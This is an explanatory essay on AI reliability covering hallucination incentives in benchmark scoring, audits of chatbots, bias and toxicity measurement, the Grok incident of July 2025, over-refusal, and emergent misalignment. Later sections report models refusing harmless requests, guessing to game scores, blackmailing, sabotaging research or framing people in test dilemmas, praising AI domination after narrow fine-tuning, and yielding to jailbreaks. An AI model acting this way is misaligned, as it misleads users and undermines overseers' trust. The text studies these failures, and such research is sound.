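Training a model to express uncertainty is also difficult. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer "I don't know" to a question about an obscure painter. If the model has already learned the answer, the example trains it to claim ignorance falsely. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that ordinary post-training makes calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4.

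### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame confident false answers on the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p when it answers and zero when it abstains, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

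Two models might correctly answer the same 70 questions on a 100-question test. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets 3 right and scores 73. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gave 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but even its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They therefore think that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because a model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure would do better on those tests but worse on many others.

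They propose a penalty for wrong answers, announced in the question itself. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is the better choice exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

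For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The text of the 2025 paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. With no penalty, the same guess would score 0.6 points on average. The table shows the expected score for other cases.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
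|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better under a heavy penalty and a model that guesses more scores better under a light one, so developers can reasonably disagree about which is better. If the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

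The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how a test-taker can maximise its score. The claim about real models holds only if developers also train and select them for high benchmark scores, and if this pressure is strong enough to shape how they respond to ordinary users. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. There are other possible causes. Yona and colleagues mention that users may prefer decisive answers, and that developers are often unwilling to give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. A developer might therefore train a model to guess even if every benchmark penalised guessing.

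Penalising wrong answers makes more sense for some tasks than for others. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to SWE-bench, where models write patches for software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of a benchmark that does penalise errors, argues that failed attempts at new code can be useful, whereas nobody benefits from a made-up fact. A programmer loses a few minutes when a patch fails its tests, but a wrong birthday may go into a biography unchecked.

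### Whether penalties change behaviour

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested whether a model answers differently when the prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence score with each answer and listed five principles in the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions, all of which had answers, came from PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts.

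They compared this prompt with the question alone and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Each cell below shows the share of questions the model answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Bare question | Simple instruction | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% wrong | 29%, 22% wrong | 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% wrong | 70%, 33% wrong | 71%, 32% wrong |
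| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% wrong | 0.2%, 12% wrong | 45%, 52% wrong |

Prompting changes models' behaviour, and part of the improvement comes from abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it guess anyway to see whether its answer would have been right. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones. The effect of the simple instruction was much less predictable. Gemini avoided about as many errors with it as with the full prompt, but Llama abstained on almost every question.

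The models weren't calculating expected scores, however. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, where p is the chance of being right, so p must be above 70%. A model that followed this rule with accurate confidence would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on about 64%.

More extreme payoffs make this clearer. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. This raised the break-even chance from 70% to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, the share of wrong answers fell to about 29%. A model maximizing its score would then never answer, since a right answer earned only 1 point. GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the right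 answers it had. It seems to have reacted to the suggestion that abstaining was welcome, and hardly at all to the size of the penalty.

Announced payoffs may not be necessary, since an operator can instead ask for a confidence score with each answer and hide the lowest-scoring answers. Zong and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini, hiding as many answers as the model had withheld under the full prompt. Of the remaining answers, 32% were wrong, slightly fewer than with the full prompt. The full prompt did better on the other two models.

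The experiment used small models answering short questions and did not retrain them, so it does not test the main prediction of Kalai and colleagues, that developers would produce more restrained models if the leading benchmarks penalised errors. The record of a benchmark that already penalises errors is at least suggestive.

### Knowledge and restraint on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The test measures what a model can recall, so it is a poor guide to how an assistant performs when it can look things up. The headline score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t = 0.5.

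The testing company behind it, Artificial Analysis, reports two other numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Many readers mistake this rate for the share of answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it fails to get right, or roughly 57%. Even the most knowledgeable model therefore gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

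The table shows results per 100 questions for Claude Fable 5.2 and two invented models. The last column scores the same answers with the heavier penalty of 3 points.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 |
| Invented cautious model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 58 | 54 |
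| Invented model that always answers | 79 | 21 | 0 | 100% | 58 | 16 |

The cautious model loses to Fable under a penalty of 1 and beats it under a penalty of 3. Which one is better depends on what a wrong answer costs the person asking. (Fable might also abstain more if its instructions announced the heavier penalty.)

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that abstains on most of what it can't answer. The three best net scores, from 67 down to 64, all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so the two Gemini 4 models can score no higher than 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits their accuracy to about 66%. They therefore give fewer right answers than Fable, and between 1 and 4 wrong ones per 100 questions. These figures don't show how many right answers they withheld.

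Yona and colleagues found a similar pattern on SimpleQA Verified, another benchmark of factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made few errors also gave fewer right answers, and none combined high accuracy with few errors.

Models have nevertheless improved quickly on AA-Omniscience. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had set a new top score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. The top score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models have improved even more at holding back when they do not know the answer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported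 a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, while the best Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain the rise. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the scores on the two parts differed by only 0.2 points on average. The fall in hallucination rates fits the idea that developers respond to how benchmarks score errors, but doesn't prove it, because the models also changed in many other ways over the same year.

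### Audits of deployed assistants

AI assistants can search the web, which should help with facts that a model hasn't stored, but search also seems to have made them less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, after they gained live search. They then drew on whatever the web contained, including sites set up to spread false stories. Kalai and colleagues had warned that search alone wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing reliable.

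Other audits also found that chatbots rarely decline to answer. In a test described in BMJ Future Health (2026), five chatbots were asked 250 health questions and consistently answered in confident language with few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and may have been safety measures rather than admissions of ignorance. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models on questions that citizens ask about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the chatbots rarely admitted not knowing something and tried to answer every query.

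Measured error rates depend heavily on the questions and on what the auditors count as an error. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an evaluation of about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports that sourcing was the most common issue, with serious problems such as missing or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. For Gemini the figure was 72%. An answer with a bad source can still be true, so these numbers aren't rates of falsehood, but a reader who follows the link may find nothing to support the claim.

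Two audits before the American midterm elections of November 2026 measured errors more directly. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on practical questions about voting. In October, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the test.

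Part of the gap between 36% and 14% may come from answer length. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 34%. At the same accuracy, a short reply that gives only a deadline has a 4% chance of being wrong. So the share of answers with at least one error can't be compared with an error rate for single facts.

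The average error rate in the voting test also hides large differences between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Some errors mattered more than others, and Bot Mutiny gives 5.9% as the share of answers that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic's best model leads AA-Omniscience, but recalling difficult facts is a different skill from finding the current rules for one district.

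The companies dispute some of these findings. In NPR's story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. Google raised a similar objection to a test by the British charity Full Fact (2026) of false claims and fake images, saying that the testers had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. An assistant's system prompt, search tool and filters can all differ between the developer interface and the public product, so an audit that uses the developer interface doesn't always test exactly what the public uses, though it comes close.

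### The same question on different days

Most audits test each question once, so they can't show whether the next user will get the same answer. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

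Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and in one of these the model abandoned a coherent answer. With only 22 questions, the study shows what kinds of error occur better than it shows how often they occur.

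### Compared with searching

An error rate doesn't show whether people would have been better informed without the chatbot, since web pages and newspapers contain errors too. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) tested this by randomly assigning people in Britain to use either a chatbot (Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral) or ordinary internet search. Each person answered questions about four political topics before and after researching two of them, with the other two serving as a comparison.

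The British government's AI Security Institute, which reported the results, found that belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. It is good evidence that chatbots with a real error rate can leave people better informed, and the models were much weaker than today's. But the study measured beliefs about broad political issues, and an average gain in knowledge doesn't help someone who needs the registration deadline for a particular district and is given the wrong date.

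## Bias and toxicity: faults judged by norms rather than facts

A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot can look up the right one. But no reference can settle whether a recommendation letter was fair to its subject, or whether a joke about a religion went too far, because people disagree about the standard.

A model is biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups differently and the task does not justify the difference. The task does justify some differences, such as a medical assistant asking women but not men whether they might be pregnant. Solaiman and colleagues warn that automated tests for stereotypes can flag neutral facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. Toxic output is abusive, hateful or demeaning by some stated standard.

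People can disagree about whether a model is fair even when they agree on every fact, and more testing won't settle that disagreement. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group A and 50 in group B are qualified. A model that recommends exactly the qualified applicants will recommend 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To recommend 55% of each, it would have to turn down five qualified people from group A and recommend five unqualified people from group B. An employer who wants equally qualified people to have equal chances will prefer the first result, while one who suspects that the qualifications themselves reflect past discrimination may prefer the second.

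### Detecting a gap of four points

Bias usually shows only across many outputs, whereas a factual error such as a wrong date can be found in one. Suppose a model screens CVs and recommends 52% of the applicants from one group and 48% of equally good applicants from another. Each applicant sees one decision, which doesn't show what someone from the other group would have received. A recruiter who reads 50 of the model's assessments, 25 from each group, can hardly detect the bias either, because a gap of four percentage points amounts to one person.

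To find such a gap, a tester has to decide how much error to tolerate. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap (5% significance), and should find a gap of the expected size 80% of the time when there is one (80% power). These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.52 − 0.48)² ≈ 2,450

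The tester therefore needs about 4,900 decisions in all. With only 100 per group, the same test would find the gap about 9% of the time. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases:

| Share recommended in each group | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 |
| 52% and 48% | 2,450 |
| 51% and 49% | 9,800 |

A small gap still matters when a system handles many people. If a model recommends 52% of applicants from one group and 48% from another, and 100,000 people from each group apply, about 4,000 fewer from the second group get a recommendation.

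Someone who can run the model can do better by submitting each CV twice and changing only the name. Suppose the verdict is the same for both names on 90% of the CVs, favours the first group's name on 7% and the second group's on 3%. The gap is still four points, but about 490 pairs are enough to detect it because differences in CV quality no longer add noise. A single pair with different verdicts proves little, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

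Solaiman and colleagues note that many evaluations compare only two groups, although people belong to several at once. To find gaps of this size among eight combinations of sex and ethnicity, a tester needs about 19,600 cases. The eight combinations also form 28 pairs, so if each pair is tested at 5% significance, one or two will probably look biased by chance.

### Where bias comes from

Text written by people contains their prejudices, and a model trained to imitate the text learns them. Some groups also appear less often in the text, or appear mostly in what others write about them. Training data are only one source of bias. Solaiman and colleagues also trace it to decisions throughout development, including ones that look purely technical, such as compressing a model so that it needs less computing power or adding noise to protect people's privacy.

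The people who label data are another source of bias. Annotators differ in how they perceive race, and their experience affects what they regard as an insult. When a developer reduces their votes to a single label, the minority view disappears. If three of ten annotators belong to the group a remark is about, and only those three find it demeaning, a majority vote records the remark as harmless.

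Preference training adds to the difficulty because raters choose between answers they can see. They will mark down an answer that insults a group, but they can't mark down a four-point gap across thousands of applicants, because no single comparison shows it.

### Overt and covert bias

Bias is overt when it appears in a model's response to a question that names a group, and covert when the model treats people differently because of a cue that correlates with the group, such as a postcode or a way of speaking. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed how much the two can differ in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

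The researchers adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used tweets in African American English and standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each text in a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the first version, the model associates it with African American English.

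The team ran this test on 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 2,019 tweets and their translations into standard English, and about 2,000 more tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. Both sets of tweets gave similar results overall. The adjectives came from studies of Americans' racial stereotypes dating back to 1933, so the models could be compared with people. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five stereotypes in the 1933 study. Judged by the favourability of their top adjectives, the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people.

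When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every top adjective was positive when the prompt named the group and negative when it contained only the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues then tested how dialect affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In a second set of trials, for first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. By the formula above, detecting gaps of this size takes about 810 cases per group for convictions and 1,230 for death sentences. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The occupations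 they associated least with the dialect, including psychologist, professor and economist, required a university degree.

Courts don't decide guilt from tweets, so these percentages don't predict the outcomes of real trials. To check whether the models react badly to any unusual English, the researchers tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and deliberately garbled text. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results.

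### Did training hide the bias or reduce it?

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which did not have it, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named in the prompt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect present | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt score rose sharply, while the small change in the covert score could easily be chance. The gap between the two grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points because the overt answers improved. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hides racism on the surface and leaves it intact underneath. They also write that models trained this way show stronger covert prejudice, but their direct comparison doesn't establish that, because the difference in strength was not statistically significant either.

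The comparison also rests on nine prompts, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement, and GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than its preference training. RoBERTa and T5, which had no preference training, also gave more favourable overt answers than people in any of the surveys, so something else can produce favourable overt answers. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filtering the training data is part of the explanation. Developers know what overt racism looks like and remove it, whereas common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

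Larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. This casts doubt on the hope that bias will go away as models understand dialects better.

A good score on a bias test may be weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because a test that names the groups can miss a model that reacts only to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that most tests named the groups. The newest model in the study dates from 2023, so it doesn't show how prejudiced current assistants are.

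More recent evidence shows that dialect can also lower a model's accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. Speakers of that dialect get a worse service even if they never read anything offensive. Stanford HAI also finds that there are no standardised data for tracking fairness over time, so it is hard to say whether models in general are getting fairer.

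### Corrections that overshoot

A developer who knows about a bias can try to correct it, but may overcorrect or apply the correction in the wrong places. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

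The correction made sense for its intended purpose. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor without describing the doctor, a model that always draws a white man is repeating a stereotype. But the same push towards variety falsifies a picture of a German soldier in 1943. Users found this fault quickly because it was visible in a single image. If a correction to CV screening overshot, turning a 48–52 split into 52–48, the new bias would be as hard to see as the old one, and a tester would again need thousands of cases to find it.

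### How classifiers score toxicity

A single output can be toxic, which makes toxicity easier to spot than bias. But no developer can have people read millions of outputs, so most measurement depends on classifiers, which are models trained on comments that people have labelled. A typical classifier gives a text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. The tester picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every output that scores above it as toxic.

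The score measures how widely readers are expected to agree that a text is toxic, but people easily mistake it for a measure of severity. A crude insult that nearly everyone dislikes may score 0.95, while a coded threat that only its targets recognise may score 0.2, even though the threat is much worse.

The best-known early test of this kind is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web text. Models such as GPT-2 completed the openings many times, and Perspective, a classifier from Google, scored the results for toxicity. Even harmless openings sometimes led to toxic completions. A rare fault becomes likely over enough attempts. If each completion has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 is about 40%.

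Solaiman and colleagues point out that many evaluations depend on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and that testers need to use the same version throughout. Otherwise a model's score may change because Google has updated the classifier, even though the model's outputs are the same.

Classifiers also disagree with people systematically. Hofmann and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which language technology misclassified African American English as hate speech. A filter with this fault would delete ordinary remarks by Black users more often than similar remarks by white users, so a measure against toxicity would itself be biased. If developers used the same filter to clean training data, the model would be trained on less of the dialect as its speakers use it.

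Context causes much of the remaining trouble. Three kinds of text are especially hard:

- Quotation. A historian may ask for an account of Nazi propaganda, and a useful answer will contain hateful sentences. The words are the same as in the original, but the purpose is to explain them.
- Satire. A parody of a bigot has to sound like one. Readers who miss the joke will reasonably find it offensive, and some who get the joke will too.
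- Reclaimed words. "Queer" was long an insult and is now many people's name for themselves. Whether it demeans anyone depends on who says it to whom, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text.

A word list can also make the opposite error and miss harmful text. "People from your background are often happier in practical jobs" is demeaning but contains no word that a list would block. Solaiman and colleagues include intrusive comments about someone's body and denials of a person's identity among the harms that a test for hate speech alone would miss.

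Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when toxic output is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 toxic answers and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers are toxic. Human reviewers can separate the toxic answers from the harmless ones, but Solaiman and colleagues note that reading hateful material takes a high psychological toll.

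### What current models do

Under ordinary conditions, recent models behave well on standard safety tests. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks on social bias, abuse, harassment and related problems. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and models from 2023 scored lower. The scores are now so close that the test can hardly distinguish the leading models.

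An average of this kind can hide a weakness, because a model with perfect scores on four benchmarks and 0.6 on the fifth would still average 0.92. The benchmarks also cover only what their makers thought to include.

Results are worse when users try to defeat the safeguards, known as jailbreaking, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. Most systems scored "good" or "very good" in normal use on AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 hazard categories. Nearly every score fell after jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. An ordinary user of a leading assistant will therefore probably see little abusive text, but this depends on what other people can put into the conversation, as xAI found in July 2025.

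### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public through its account on the social network X. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update to code upstream of the bot reactivated discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to xAI, the faulty version ran for 16 hours. JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* describes how Grok posted antisemitic and violent messages and praised Adolf Hitler during that time.

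xAI's engineers searched for the cause by running experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions. The Grok account published the result, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025) described it as presumably an explanation of "Mecha-Hitler", a name from the episode). The engineers blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

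None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. Their effect depended on the thread. Where a thread already contained hate speech, matching its tone meant producing more, and xAI found that this instruction led Grok to prioritise earlier posts over responsible behaviour. In some cases, Grok violated its stated values in order to be engaging. Users could get hateful replies by posting in a hateful tone, much as others had done with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

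xAI suspended the replies, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". In its apology on 12 July, the company said that the underlying model was not the cause.

Musk was less sure that instructions were the whole problem. In a post from the same day, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. Both explanations can be true. The update explains why the behaviour began that night and stopped when the code was removed. But instructions can only draw out text the model can produce, and a model with a stronger disposition against praising Hitler might not have followed the three lines.

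### Refusing too much

The easiest way to avoid toxic output is to refuse requests, but a model that refuses every request is useless. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. Google said that Gemini, besides its misplaced diversity, had become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

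A model's refusal rate on toxic prompts needs to be read alongside its refusal rate on harmless ones. Cecchini and colleagues compared 11 models in a 2024 study that Stanford HAI summarises. Llama 2 7B scored highest for avoiding toxicity, at 0.98, while Mistral 7B scored 0.39. GPT-4 led on accuracy and on robustness, which is how well a model copes with altered input. Llama 2's high score could mean that it recognised abuse well or that it refused readily. Only a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous can distinguish the two, and HELM Safety includes one such set, XSTest.

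Which outputs are acceptable also depends on norms. A novelist writing a racist character and a parent setting up a homework helper want different behaviour from the same model. An operator can partly solve this with separate instructions for each product, but these still leave unclear cases to the model.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Stanford HAI lists several experiments in which improving one measure made another worse. Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To protect privacy, they added noise during training so that nobody could work out whose photograph was in the data. Privacy improved on all four sets, but fairness declined and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. Methods meant to improve fairness worked only on the set with the greatest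 imbalance between groups, and they made the classifiers less robust and harder to explain.

Showing the classifiers more varied images made them more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. None of the methods improved all four properties.

Wasif and colleagues studied a case in which several hospitals trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans without exchanging the scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. The damage was greatest at hospitals with little data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%, because small datasets can't absorb the noise the protection adds. Encryption kept the results more even between hospitals but required two to three times as much computation.

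These are narrow classifiers, and Stanford HAI says the studies don't cover general-purpose systems. Cecchini and colleagues provide weaker evidence of a trade-off, because they compared different companies' models instead of changing one model and measuring the effects. There is also evidence against a trade-off. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy. For all ten, it found a fix that improved the targeted benchmarks without degrading the model's capabilities, so making a model safer doesn't have to make it less capable. But Claude worked on one failure at a time, and a better score on a targeted benchmark doesn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere.

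### How far training generalises

Training can change a model's behavior much more widely than its developers intended. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several findings that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the experiment that named the effect, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised AI domination in conversations unrelated to code.

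In the same study, the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user. Later work found that even training on individually innocent facts about a person's life can produce broad misalignment, so a developer can't rule it out by checking each training example for harmful content.

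By contrast, training for good behaviour has often generalised too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an older Claude model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. They first tried training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved properly, but this cut the rate only to 15%.

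They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, with extra instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A third dataset, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas instead of facing them itself, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount. The most important step in preparing this dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

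The most important comparison is on tests unlike the training data. Training on near copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Such training is risky because it hides the problem without fixing most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit.

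Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. The experiments support this fairly well. However, the answers with reasons were also better written and more thoughtful, so the reasons may not explain the whole effect. The dilemmas were also artificial, and the developer tested its own models.

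In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than the May results but doesn't contradict them, since they showed that some training carries over to new situations but the most obvious kind doesn't. Developers can't yet reliably tell in advance whether their training will carry over.

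A developer could train a model on pairs of job applications, one in African American English and one in standard English, until it rated both equally. The developer still wouldn't know whether the model had learned to ignore dialect whenever it judges people, or only when it reads job applications. To find out, the developer would have to test it on other decisions and other dialects, with hundreds or thousands of cases for each.

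## Training on users' approval

Besides hired raters and automatic tests, developers can learn about a model's answers from the people who use it. What users type and click can reach a model by three routes:

- The conversation. The model reads what the user has just written and, in some systems, notes saved from earlier conversations, called memory. This changes the answers that one user gets, but the model's weights stay the same.
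- Ratings. Users click a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, and the developer turns the clicks into a reward for preference training. This changes the weights, and therefore the answers that everyone gets.
- Text. The developer adds what users write to the training data, and the model learns to imitate it.

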